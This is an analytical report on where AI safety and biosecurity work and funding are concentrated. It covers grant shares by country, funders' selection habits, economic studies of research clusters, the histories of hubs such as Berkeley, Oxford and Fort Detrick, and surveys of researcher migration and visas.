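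| Main country of work | AI safety, $ million | Share | Biosecurity, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.9 | 63% | 0.8 | 28% |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | 9% | 0.6 | 20% |
| Other countries | 2.7 | 9% | 1.5 | 52% |
| Online, several countries or unclear | 5.7 | 19% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 30.1 | | 2.9 | |

The US share for AI safety is probably between 63 and 82 per cent, the higher figure assuming that every recipient in the "unclear" row is American. The other countries are the Czech Republic, Switzerland, Kenya, Singapore, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Israel. Kenya and Singapore together received about 2 per cent. No recipient with a clear base was in China, India, Latin America or Tallinn's own country, Estonia.

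If grants are counted by the charity that receives them, the American share of the AI money rises to about 89 per cent and the British share falls below 5 per cent. This is because many small groups use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts and administers donations for them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California, for example, receives the $369,000 for the ILINA Program in Nairobi and the $719,000 allotted to the Oxford China Policy Lab. A researcher who relied on tax records would therefore conclude that little of this money left the United States.

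The biosecurity column has only four grants. Switzerland appears to lead because of one of them, a recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that screens orders for synthetic DNA. That money goes to SecureBio in Massachusetts, and the other three grants also go to American charities. The US share of biosecurity funding is therefore 28 per cent by place of work and 100 per cent by receiving charity.

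Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives a larger sample of 24 biosecurity grants, worth $32.1 million in total, from about late 2023 to March 2025. American recipients got 74 per cent of the money, British ones 23 per cent and the University of Pretoria in South Africa 2 per cent. Nearly all the British money came in two grants, $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $2.3 million to Exscientia, a drug company then based in Oxford. The South African grant pays for a study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs.

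The period covered affects each country's share as much as the method does. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* gives award dates for the nine most recent of these grants, from September 2024 to March 2025. They total $21.2 million, of which 96 per cent went to American organisations and none to British ones. Both periods are valid, but in a small field one large grant can change a country's share from almost nothing to nearly a quarter.

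The published record of grants is also far from complete. Biosecurity grants dated 2025 total $9.5 million, about 15 per cent of the $65 million Coefficient Giving later reported for that year. Delays in publication affect the AI safety record too. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 184 grants for 2025 but only 46 for 2026, although it expected to spend far more in 2026.

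Despite these gaps, American money clearly supports hubs elsewhere. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling about £1.2 million to LISA, the shared office in London. Mapping this money to its recipient in London is better for finding where people work, but mapping it to its funder in San Francisco is better for judging whose change of plans could put them out of work.

### Funders common to both fields

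Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund are the clearest examples of philanthropic funders that support both fields. Coefficient Giving committed about five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2025, and Tallinn's fund about eleven times as much.

A third funder, Longview, runs the Emerging Challenges Fund for smaller donors. In 2025 the fund supported AI policy in the United States and Europe, as well as research on whether AI could speed up the misuse of biology. Sentinel Bio is a biosecurity fund that also pays for work on AI policy and has a partnership with CEPI to control access to biological AI models that someone could misuse.

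The British and American governments also support both fields, mostly through separate agencies. The UK AI Security Institute is an exception because it tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, which serves both fields.

Some recipients depend on the same two donors. Open Philanthropy's list includes three grants to SecureBio totalling $8 million, and Tallinn's fund recommended another $754,000 for it, in addition to the SecureDNA money. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also appears on both lists. Having two large donors is safer than having one, but Moskovitz and Tallinn both made their fortunes in technology, so a fall in technology shares could affect both donors.

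### How funders choose, and whom they miss

Coefficient Giving says it made its recent AI grants mainly because of urgency. It thinks AI could transform society within a few years and that organisations need time to hire before more donors arrive. It therefore encourages groups with a good record to expand, and pays for computing and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies. It also wants staff at the leading AI companies to leave and start safety projects.

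Together, these reasons can lead a funder to concentrate its money in existing hubs, even though none of them is about geography. Groups with a long record are mostly in the Bay Area and London, and so are the companies whose staff the funder hopes will become founders. Higher salaries also matter most where AI companies compete for the same people.

Fast grantmaking may add to this effect. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that about 30 people there work on AI safety grants, which would mean each handles more than $30 million in 2026. With so little time per grant, these staff have good reason to rely on people and organisations they already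 know.

Other funders choose what to fund based on the problem they want to solve. Sentinel Bio looks for "chokepoints", such as companies that make DNA to order, where controlling access can prevent misuse. It can therefore fund work wherever these companies or the people who set their standards are, and it has recently hired a strategy adviser for Asia.

Applicants outside the hubs complain that funders are less likely to notice them. The bulletin offers some support for this, since it says Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* also argues that such a large and busy funder can easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000. That argument is about size rather than location, but a new group in a city without other safety organisations is likely to be small and to know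 few people who could recommend it.

Open applications may help groups outside the established hubs. Tallinn's fund invites them, and its 2025 list includes groups in Nairobi, Singapore and Prague. But the people who assess applications can still come from the hubs. Two of the nine named assessors, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, for which the fund recommended $1.6 million. Nearly all of that came from a panel on which neither served, so the fund's figures give no reason to think they favoured their own institute. The figures do suggest that well-connected organisations are noticed more easily.

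The lists of successful grants can't show whether funders treat applicants elsewhere fairly. A low share for India or Brazil could mean that few groups there applied, that assessors thought their proposals were weaker, or that funders hadn't heard of them. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if funders published the countries of the applicants they reject and of the groups they consider but never approach.

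## Economic theory and causal studies of why research clusters

Funders who prefer established groups help keep research in a few cities, but many industries cluster without any donors. Economists attribute much of this clustering to agglomeration economies, the productivity gains from working near others in the same line of work. The larger these gains are, the more output a field would lose by spreading out more evenly across more hubs.

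### Marshall's three mechanisms

Alfred Marshall, a Cambridge economist, gave three reasons in *Principles of Economics* (1890) why firms in one trade settle near one another.

Research organisations in the same place share a labour market. If an interpretability researcher's nonprofit in Berkeley loses its main grant, she can apply to several other safety organisations without moving. This makes it less risky to specialise, and employers who need her skills can find her quickly. Specialising and hiring specialists are both riskier in a city with only one such employer.

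Research organizations in a cluster also share suppliers. High-containment laboratories need technicians to test air filters and certify sealed cabinets. Ten laboratories in one city can provide enough work for a local firm, while an isolated laboratory may have to fly someone in. Small AI safety groups similarly benefit from shared offices such as Constellation and LISA.

Finally, knowledge spreads among people who work near each other. A researcher might hear over lunch that a popular test for deceptive behaviour gives false alarms, months before anyone publishes the result. Marshall wrote that the secrets of a trade are "in the air" where an industry clusters. Murata and Nakajima (2026) set out to test this claim in *Marshall meets Bartik*.

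It matters which mechanism is strongest because visits and conferences can carry knowledge to other cities but can't give a researcher in Nairobi ten potential employers. *Spreading Big Ideas?*, a study of how highly inventive companies affect the inventors around them, found that the effect was positive overall, grew with time and reached inventors in other technologies. This is some evidence that ideas moving between fields mattered more than shared suppliers or easier hiring.

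### How an accident of location can last

Suppose that each doubling of a research community makes its members 5 per cent more productive. City A has 16 researchers because an early founder happened to live there, and City B has two. City B has better laboratories, which make anyone who works there 10 per cent more productive. But City A's community is eight times as large, or three doublings, which makes its members about 16 per cent more productive, so a newcomer does better in City A. All 18 researchers would be more productive if they were all in City B, but no researcher in City A would gain by moving there alone.

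Economists call this lock-in. In this example, City A keeps attracting newcomers once it is about four times as large as City B, whatever the original reason for its lead. A field's presence in a city is therefore weak evidence that the city suits the field. An employer or funder large enough to move many people at once could end the lock-in.

Lock-in can produce one cluster or several. In models of industrial location from around 1990, the economist Brian Arthur found that one location tends to take the whole industry if the gains from clustering keep growing with the cluster's size, but several clusters can survive if the gains level off. Data are needed to show how large these gains are and how they change as a hub grows.

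### Inventors in large American clusters

Productive people tend to move to places where their field is already strong. A hub can therefore have high output per person without making anyone more productive. Causal studies try to separate the effect of who moves there from the effect of being there, often by following the same people as their surroundings change.

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure how clustering affects productivity. It uses data on 109,846 inventors in the United States and defines a cluster as the inventors in one city and one research field. The ten largest clusters in each field had 69 per cent of American inventors in computer science, 77 per cent in semiconductors and 59 per cent in biology.

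Moretti compared how many patents each inventor produced in years when the cluster around them was larger and in years when it was smaller. His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, meaning that a 1 per cent larger cluster was associated with about 0.07 per cent more patents per inventor.

He also studied the decline of Kodak, the photography company that dominated research in Rochester, New York. The market for film collapsed as digital cameras replaced it, and from 1996 to 2007 Rochester's research cluster shrank by about half relative to other cities. Patenting by Rochester inventors who worked for other firms, outside photography, also fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors elsewhere.

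That is a much larger fall than Moretti's main estimate predicts, since an elasticity of 0.0676 implies a drop of less than 5 per cent when a cluster halves. Kodak may have mattered to its neighbours in ways not captured by a headcount, or Rochester may have had other troubles at the same time. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with data from only one city.

Wiebe (2026) reanalysed the broader data in a comment on Moretti's paper and found that two of the paper's main tests of causation don't hold up. One, an event study, tracks inventors' output before and after they change city. Moretti's model didn't use the change in cluster size that came with the move. When Wiebe rebuilt the model to use it, he found that cluster size had no effect on patenting.

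The other test used an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence on cluster size that should affect patenting only through cluster size. Moretti based his on changes in the number of inventors in other cities. Because of a coding error, the program subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city over time. With the error fixed, the estimate is no longer statistically significant.

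These results don't prove that clusters have no effect. Wiebe notes that the data may misclassify some moves, which would hide a real gain. Cluster size and patenting are also still correlated, with an elasticity of 0.0588 in a sample that other researchers can reproduce. But there isn't good evidence that cluster size causes the extra patents, since something else, such as a local subsidy, could increase both.

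The extra patents may also be worth less. In the appendix to his comment, Wiebe finds that doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 5 per cent fewer citations per patent. He suggests that firms in large clusters may file more patents for use in lawsuits. When patents are weighted by their citations, the association between cluster size and output is weaker but still positive.

In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe writes that Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety, hired him to extend Moretti's paper because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing policy grants. He advises readers not to change their views much based on Moretti's paper. None of the ten problems he lists concerns the Kodak case.

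### When a leading inventor arrives

Murata and Nakajima avoid some of these problems by using income tax rates. They define top inventors as the 5 per cent with the most patents over the previous ten years, and count 9,178 moves by them within the United States from 1977 to 2009. Places that attract top inventors also produce many patents, but this correlation alone doesn't show which causes which. They therefore predict arrivals in each area from tax rates in other states, which should have no direct effect on local research.

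The arrival of one more top inventor raised patenting by local inventors by 6 per cent. The gain was 4 per cent among local inventors who had never worked for the same organisation as the newcomer or shared a patent with them. This is the best evidence among these studies that knowledge spreads beyond a single employer. A possible weakness is that high taxes elsewhere may bring in investors and executives as well as top inventors, and their arrival could also raise local patenting.

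The 6 per cent is an average and can't apply everywhere. Local inventors in a typical area filed about 86 patents a year, so one arrival would add about five. The area around Santa Clara in Silicon Valley averaged more than 4,300 a year, so one arrival would add an implausibly large 260. The percentage gain per arrival is probably smaller in the largest hubs.

In *Benefiting Colleagues but not the City*, Zacchia (2018) also followed star inventors who changed city, but came to a different conclusion about who benefits. Close collaborators in the new city had a large and lasting increase in patents, even excluding those they produced with the star. He found no such benefit for other inventors in the city. If he is right, a newcomer helps a hub mainly through working relationships, and a nearby researcher without those relationships gains little.

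### Laboratories moved by asbestos

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studied how those relationships begin. In 1997 the Jussieu campus in Paris began removing asbestos from its buildings, which took 17 years. A separate public body managed the work, and laboratories often had to move at short notice with little say over where they went, so many ended up with neighbours they hadn't chosen.

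Catalini combined the laboratories' locations with 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. Pairs that came together became 3.5 times as likely to collaborate, though only 0.4 per cent of pairs collaborated in any given year.

Separation had no significant effect on whether a pair worked together. Sharing a building seems to help people find collaborators, with whom they can then keep working from farther apart. Clancy, who reviews innovation research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly concludes that being in the same city matters most for starting relationships.

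Distance still affected the quality of the work. Pairs in the same building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, although they also seemed to take on more weak projects. Most of the increase in collaboration came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, such as those working on different subjects. Their joint papers were also more likely to have a high impact.

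The average distance between two laboratories was only 170 metres, so even the separated ones were a short walk apart. The study is therefore better evidence about who should share a building than about which city they should live in, and it can't show that a team split between London and San Francisco would work equally well.

### Meetings and remote teams

*Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* describes a study by Atkin, Chen and Popov, who used smartphone locations to identify meetings between employees of different Silicon Valley firms. Firms whose employees met were more likely to cite each other's patents later, which supports the idea that meetings help spread knowledge. Ideas also travel within companies, and 80.7 per cent of American inventors work for a firm that has inventors in other technology clusters. Google DeepMind, which has safety staff in both London and California,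 can move knowledge between hubs this way.

*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu, analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the previous half-century. Teams whose members worked in different cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one city, across all fields, periods and team sizes. A paper scored highly as a breakthrough if later researchers cited it without also citing the work it built on.

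In their data on who did what, members of remote teams tended to collaborate on technical tasks late in a project and were less likely to conceive the idea or design the research together. This may explain why remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs, and it fits Catalini's finding that distance affects quality. Unlike Catalini's study, however, their study has no outside event that forced teams apart, so researchers may choose remote partners for projects that were already unlikely to produce a breakthrough, such as adding a specialist's measurements to an established method.

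### What happens when colleagues disappear

If nearby colleagues raise a scientist's output, losing them should reduce it. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others none. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained. Those whose departments lost more or better colleagues did not become less productive as a result, even when the dismissed scientists were very distinguished.

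This is strong evidence against a general benefit from working near good colleagues. It comes from a time when many scientists worked alone, so it may understate the benefit in fields where teams are the norm. Waldinger's earlier paper *Quality Matters* found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse when their departments lost good professors. Proximity may therefore matter more to people in training than to established researchers.

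In *Superstar Extinction*, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used the unexpected deaths of 112 leading life scientists who were still active to measure how such a loss affects collaborators. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The drop depended more on how close the two scientists' subjects were than on whether they had worked in the same place, so a leading scientist's influence seems to reach well beyond their own city.

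A second study by Azoulay and colleagues, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star scientist's death, collaborators published less in the star's field, while researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. A leading scientist can therefore help close colleagues while discouraging outsiders with other ideas.

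### What doubling a cluster would do

With an elasticity of α, doubling the size of a cluster multiplies each member's output by 2 to the power α. Moretti's estimate of 0.0676 implies an increase of 4.8 per cent. A researcher who wrote five papers a year would produce one extra paper about every four years. The table applies the same calculation to Wiebe's estimates.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Change in output when cluster size doubles |
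|---|---|---|
| Moretti, main estimate | 0.0676 | +4.8% |
| Wiebe, reproducible sample | 0.0588 | +4.2% |
| Wiebe, smallest quarter of clusters | 0.0192 | +1.3% |
| Wiebe, largest quarter of clusters | 0.1432 | +10.4% |
| Wiebe, least prolific 90 per cent of inventors | −0.0346 | −2.4% |

All the rows except the last cover only the most prolific tenth of inventors. The figure for the smallest clusters is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The last row suggests that large clusters may crowd out ordinary inventors, though none of these estimates proves cause and effect.

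The gain to someone who moves is also different from the gain to the world. McAleese's larger entries include 223 technical AI safety staff in the San Francisco Bay Area and 119 in London. On Moretti's main estimate, a researcher who moved from London to the Bay Area would become about 4 per cent more productive. The tiny gains to each of her new colleagues would almost cancel out the tiny losses to each of her old ones.

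The world would therefore gain less than 5 per cent of one researcher's output, while the Bay Area would gain more than one researcher's full output, nearly all of it at London's expense. Judging a hub by its own growth would greatly exaggerate what it had added to the field.

Small gains can still add up across a country. Wiebe calculated the effect of spreading the inventors in each field equally across American cities. If a given percentage increase in cluster size raises patenting by the same percentage in every cluster, the most prolific inventors would produce about 9 per cent fewer patents. If the gains are larger in large clusters, as his corrected estimates suggest, the loss would be 24 to 35 per cent. Weighting patents by citations reduces the loss considerably, and if cluster size doesn't cause the extra patents, there may be no loss.

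### Applying the evidence to AI safety and biosecurity

Catalini's result probably applies best to AI safety and biosecurity, because it concerns how researchers in different subjects meet. Technical AI safety and laboratory biosecurity have few cities in common, so a machine-learning researcher and a virologist who could study AI-assisted misuse together may never meet. Putting such people in one building for a few months could be more useful than adding another safety researcher to an office full of them. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which spending just 90 minutes in a room together made scientists at one university 75 per cent more likely to apply jointly for a grant.

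The findings on remote teams may also apply to AI safety, where many researchers still disagree about which problems to work on. Members of those teams were less likely to work together on choosing problems and designing experiments. Running a finished evaluation on another set of models is easier to do remotely.

Moretti's numbers are a poor guide to AI safety or biosecurity. AI safety is a small field, and it isn't obvious whom to count as part of a cluster. A safety researcher in San Francisco can learn from thousands of engineers who build AI systems but don't work on safety. Counting those engineers would make the Bay Area's advantage over London look much larger.

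In a small field, one prominent person can also affect which ideas others pursue. If Azoulay and colleagues' results apply, a hub built around a few leaders could be productive while deterring people who disagree with them. Neither AI safety nor biosecurity has comparable data, so this possibility is a reason for caution but hasn't been established in either field.

Patents and citations also capture little of the policy work that makes up a large part of both fields. An analyst in Washington may have the most effect through one memo that changes a rule. Being close to officials probably helps, but their time is limited, so a tenth analyst may compete with the other nine for the same meeting, whereas two laboratories can use the same idea at once.

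High-containment laboratories differ again, because governments often choose where to build them and can't easily move them. A BSL-4 laboratory may stay in place for decades because it was expensive to build, even if its scientists gain nothing from their neighbours. Biosecurity also requires restricting some of the exchange that Marshall thought made clusters productive. Colleagues at nearby laboratories can safely share advice on sealing a door or training a technician, but methods for making a virus more transmissible shouldn't circulate at all.

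## Why these cities: histories of the hubs and surveys of those who move

Most hubs in both fields began with a few people's choices when the field was tiny or had a different purpose. For example, a nonprofit with a handful of staff moved to California in 2005, and the US Army took over a small airfield in Maryland in 1943. Later arrivals had good reason to settle in the same places, much as newcomers keep choosing the larger city in the lock-in example above.

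### The Bay Area before the AI companies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its move from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area to February 2005. The reasons given in the institute's notice of the move, quoted in Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*, included better contact with donors and finding team members and collaborators.

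Other people then moved because the institute was there. In *Location discussion takeaways*, a forum discussion about leaving the Bay Area, one participant recalls that Habryka first came because of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Habryka later relaunched the online forum LessWrong, and thought he probably wouldn't have started that project without knowing one of his collaborators socially. But a participant who lived in Austin, Texas, and flew in for events did some of the groundwork. This fits Catalini's finding from the Paris laboratories that being in the same place matters more for starting a collaboration than for continuing one.

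MIRI seriously considered moving in 2020 and 2021. *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* describes how its search team spent hundreds of hours on long lists of places and narrowed them to about 30 parts of the United States. The team wanted a quiet site near nature, with room to build, where researchers could think clearly. The favourites were near Bellingham in Washington state and Peekskill in New York. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, warned that both were too far from major cities for MIRI to attract good people, especially those whose partners also needed jobs.

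In the end MIRI stayed, mainly because it had become unsure of its strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about its future needs. It had also come to see Bellingham as too isolated and was worried about Lyme disease around Peekskill. Although MIRI had helped to start the hub, by then it could not have moved it, because few people would have followed it to a remote place. *Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that, of everyone its author knew in the community around LessWrong, only five seemed like they might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

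The Bay Area would probably have become a centre of AI safety without MIRI. Google, Stanford and UC Berkeley were already there. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic in the same city in 2021. Safety researchers would have had reason to come to work at these companies even if MIRI had stayed in Georgia. MIRI's move better explains why so many of the nonprofits are in Berkeley.

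### Oxford and London

Nick Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the gift was then the largest in the university's history, and that a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Bostrom called the group the Future of Humanity Institute. If he had held a post at another university, the institute might well have started there or not started at all.

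The institute closed in 2024, but people it had trained and projects it had started continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as part of it. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Jan Leike spent time at the institute before leading alignment work at OpenAI and then moving to Anthropic. The San Francisco headcount therefore includes some people who were previously at Oxford.

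DeepMind's founders chose London more deliberately. In *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026), Demis Hassabis recalls knowing that London had talent American companies were overlooking. He expected DeepMind, founded in 2010, to have no competition for four or five years. He also wanted to show that Britain could do it. His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman thought it helped to be "somewhat removed" from Silicon Valley's way of doing things, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*. Google bought the company in 2014 for about £400 million, but Hassabis kept it in London.

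These are successful founders explaining their own decisions, and founders who chose London and failed are less likely to be interviewed. Still, the argument is plausible. Marshall describes how specialists gain from having many employers nearby, whereas Hassabis describes how an employer gains from having few rivals. That advantage lasts only until the rivals notice. Hassabis says they have, and that many large American technology companies now have their European head offices in Britain.

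The British government set up its AI institute in London in 2023, close to ministers and to DeepMind. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, to recruit and work with AI companies there. Most other governments put their institutes inside existing agencies, so their locations often resulted from decisions made decades earlier for unrelated reasons.

### Whether organisations followed their funders

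A common explanation for the Bay Area hub is that organisations moved there to be near donors. The clearest case is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. GiveWell's *Self-evaluation* lists working more closely with Good Ventures as the first reason for the move, and possibly reaching more major donors as the second. GiveWell thought that rich people in Silicon Valley might be less committed to particular charities than those in New York, and might know more of one another. Although GiveWell had never been based in San Francisco, its network there was already about as strong as its network on the East Coast.

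Good Ventures was an important donor by then. It gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012, up from $750,000 in 2011, and the two organisations shared an office after the move, according to GiveWell. In an earlier account, Coefficient Giving wrote that the two were already interviewing some job candidates together and often felt like a single team.

GiveWell isn't an AI safety organisation, but its research project with Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. The funder is in San Francisco largely because its research staff moved there to be near the donors. This history is weaker evidence about how its grantees chose their cities.

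MIRI's move only partly fits the claim. Its notice mentioned donors, but the matching campaign that began Peter Thiel's major financial support started in December 2005, ten months after the move. MIRI may have moved hoping to meet people like Thiel, but it wasn't following money he had already given. When it considered leaving 15 years later, its published criteria included whether it could recruit and whether friends and collaborators could visit easily, but not whether donors were nearby.

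Other organisations raised money without moving closer to their funders. Hassabis won DeepMind's first major investment from Thiel after talking to him about chess at a party in Thiel's home, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Martin's gift went to Oxford, where Bostrom already worked. The careers charity 80,000 Hours moved from Britain to the Bay Area in 2016 and 2017, but moved back in 2019, although its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, stayed in San Francisco.

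These few well-known cases suggest that access to donors was one reason among several, but they can't show how common that motive is. Access seems to have mattered most when an organisation needed to work with a donor every week, since a group that needs a grant once a year can fly in for the meeting.

### From weapons and malaria to biosecurity

Armed forces and public health services founded the main biosecurity sites long before the word "biosecurity" had its present meaning. In 1943 the US Army began a biological weapons programme at what is now Fort Detrick in Frederick, Maryland. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, but the army kept its defensive research on the site, where it already had suitable buildings and staff.

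The CDC is in Atlanta because malaria was worst in the South. It grew out of a wartime agency that controlled mosquitoes around military bases, and the government founded it in 1946. Malaria stopped spreading in the United States within a few years, but the agency stayed in Atlanta and took on other diseases.

Porton Down, in the English countryside near Salisbury, opened in 1916 as a testing ground for chemical weapons, and a biological weapons group joined it in 1940. The Soviet Union set up VECTOR in 1974 at Koltsovo, outside Novosibirsk in Siberia, as part of a secret biological weapons programme. VECTOR now does civilian research and holds one of the two official stocks of smallpox virus, while the CDC in Atlanta holds the other.

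All four sites changed their purpose but stayed where they were, probably because it was easier for governments to add new work to an existing site than to start again elsewhere. At Porton Down, defence and public health laboratories ended up side by side.

*Oversight Without Obstruction* (Manuel, 2008) uses figures from federal auditors to trace how American BSL-4 laboratories spread. Before 1990 there were two, at Fort Detrick and the CDC in Atlanta. Three more opened between 1990 and 2000, at Georgia State University, the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, and a private foundation in San Antonio, Texas. Georgia State is also in Atlanta, and Bethesda is within an hour's drive of Fort Detrick, so only the Texas laboratory was in a new area. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, organisations built or planned another ten.

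Some of the new laboratories were added to an old hub, Fort Detrick. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) lists three separate institutions there with BSL-4 research by 2012. Other new laboratories were in new places, such as Galveston in Texas and Hamilton in Montana. The government also deliberately spread less specialised laboratories around the country. It paid for 13 regional BSL-3 centres at universities, and most states acquired some BSL-3 capacity because each had to be able to respond to an attack.

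Local politics also affected where laboratories went. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security was considering six places for a new animal disease laboratory to replace an ageing one on Plum Island, off Long Island. At a public hearing in Butner, North Carolina, every speaker opposed it, citing concerns that included escaped mosquitoes and 25 to 30 million gallons of wastewater a year. Speakers in Mississippi and Texas all supported it, and those in Manhattan, Kansas, did so by about three to one. The department chose Manhattan, where the site was next to a biosecurity institute at Kansas State University. It therefore had some local expertise, but it was far from Atlanta and Washington.

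A government may spread its spending across the country to win votes in many states or to put a laboratory within reach of each one. Private donors lack these reasons, which may help explain why American biosecurity has more centres than AI safety, even though fewer people have chosen where to put the biosecurity centres.

### Washington and Geneva

Policy staff have to be near particular institutions. Congress sets the biodefence budget in Washington, and departments that regulate or fund laboratories have their headquarters in or near the city. A researcher there who works on biosecurity or AI policy can speak to a congressional committee's staff at short notice and may later join them.

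Geneva has less money to distribute and little power to compel anyone, but many governments meet there. The WHO is headquartered in the city, and countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, hold their meetings there. IBBIS, the DNA-screening nonprofit, is close to both. But delegates can fly in for a two-week meeting and go home, so Geneva can be central to diplomacy without having many resident specialists.

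### Where effective altruists live

Organisations' histories don't show where their potential recruits live. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, provides some evidence from a survey of effective altruists, many of whom support work on AI safety or biosecurity and some of whom work in one of the fields. But effective altruists are not a sample of either field. Most virologists and academic machine-learning researchers have nothing to do with the movement, and many respondents work on poverty or animal welfare, or are still students.

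Of the respondents, 34.4 per cent were in the United States, 13.5 per cent in the United Kingdom and 32 per cent in the rest of Europe, including 7.0 per cent in Germany and 5.8 per cent in the Netherlands. About 7 per cent were in low- and middle-income countries, about half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. The movement started in English-speaking countries and most of its writing is in English, which probably accounts for part of this pattern.

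London had the largest share of survey respondents, at 6.7 per cent, followed by the San Francisco Bay Area with 5.7, Washington with 3.8 and New York with 3.3. Most respondents lived outside the major hubs. Jobs are much more concentrated. In McAleese's count, the Bay Area and London have at least 57 per cent of technical AI safety staff, compared with 12.4 per cent of the survey's respondents.

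The two sources also rank the cities differently. McAleese's larger entries have nearly twice as many technical staff in the Bay Area as in London, while the survey has more respondents in London. This could mean Britain has more interested people than jobs for them. It could also mean London's effective altruists more often work on policy or other causes, or that organisers there were better at getting people to fill in the survey. Elsey and Moss warn that such efforts can distort a city's share.

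The survey includes casual supporters, who might be more spread out than committed people. Weighting each region by the share of its respondents who call themselves highly engaged lowers the United States' share to about 30 per cent and raises Britain's to about 20 per cent, partly because 72 per cent of respondents in Oxford describe themselves this way. Continental Europe stays at about 32 per cent, although it has few of the field's large employers.

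Many respondents had already moved. In the United Kingdom 34.1 per cent came from another country, compared with 12.4 per cent in the United States. Switzerland had the highest share, 62 per cent, mostly from Germany and then France. The main Swiss hub in the survey is Zurich, a university city where at least a third of respondents were students, which makes Geneva's international agencies a less likely explanation. The evidence that institutions attract people is slightly better for Washington, whose share of respondents has been rising apart from a spike in 2015. Elsey and Moss suggest that a turn towards policy work may be the reason.

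### What AI researchers said about moving

The most detailed survey of AI researchers' own reasons for moving predates both ChatGPT and the present visa rules. For *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (2021), Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at or taken part in leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019, and 524 completed the survey. It covered AI research of all kinds.

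Ninety-one per cent of respondents said professional opportunities mattered in deciding whether to move to another country, and 79 per cent said lifestyle and culture did. The political climate mattered to 66 per cent, personal relationships to 60 per cent, and easy immigration or incentives at the destination to a little under half. These answers support the labour-market explanation for hubs, since people mostly go where the good jobs are, but they also show why a large grant may not be enough to fill a new centre.

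| Country | Non-residents who saw more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years | Residents who called visas and immigration a serious problem for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | nearly 70% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 29% |
| China | 10% | 16% |

The countries that attracted the most interest also drew the most complaints about visas. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the United States was legal, while China's obstacles were professional, cultural and political. They acknowledge, however, that researchers may notice visa problems more in countries where employers want to hire many foreigners. China mainly appealed to people with ties to it. About half of the respondents abroad who had taken their first degree in China would consider moving there, compared with about 5 per cent of others.

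People already in the United States were also the least likely to expect to leave. Thirty-seven per cent said they were unlikely to move to any other country, compared with 14 to 23 per cent in most other common countries of residence. A country that attracts people early can therefore keep its lead. These are only intentions, though, and a 25 per cent chance of moving is far from a firm plan.

### Visas and fees

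Visa rules have changed a lot since that survey. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. Universities and some research nonprofits are exempt from the annual quota for these visas, but they had no general exemption from the charge.

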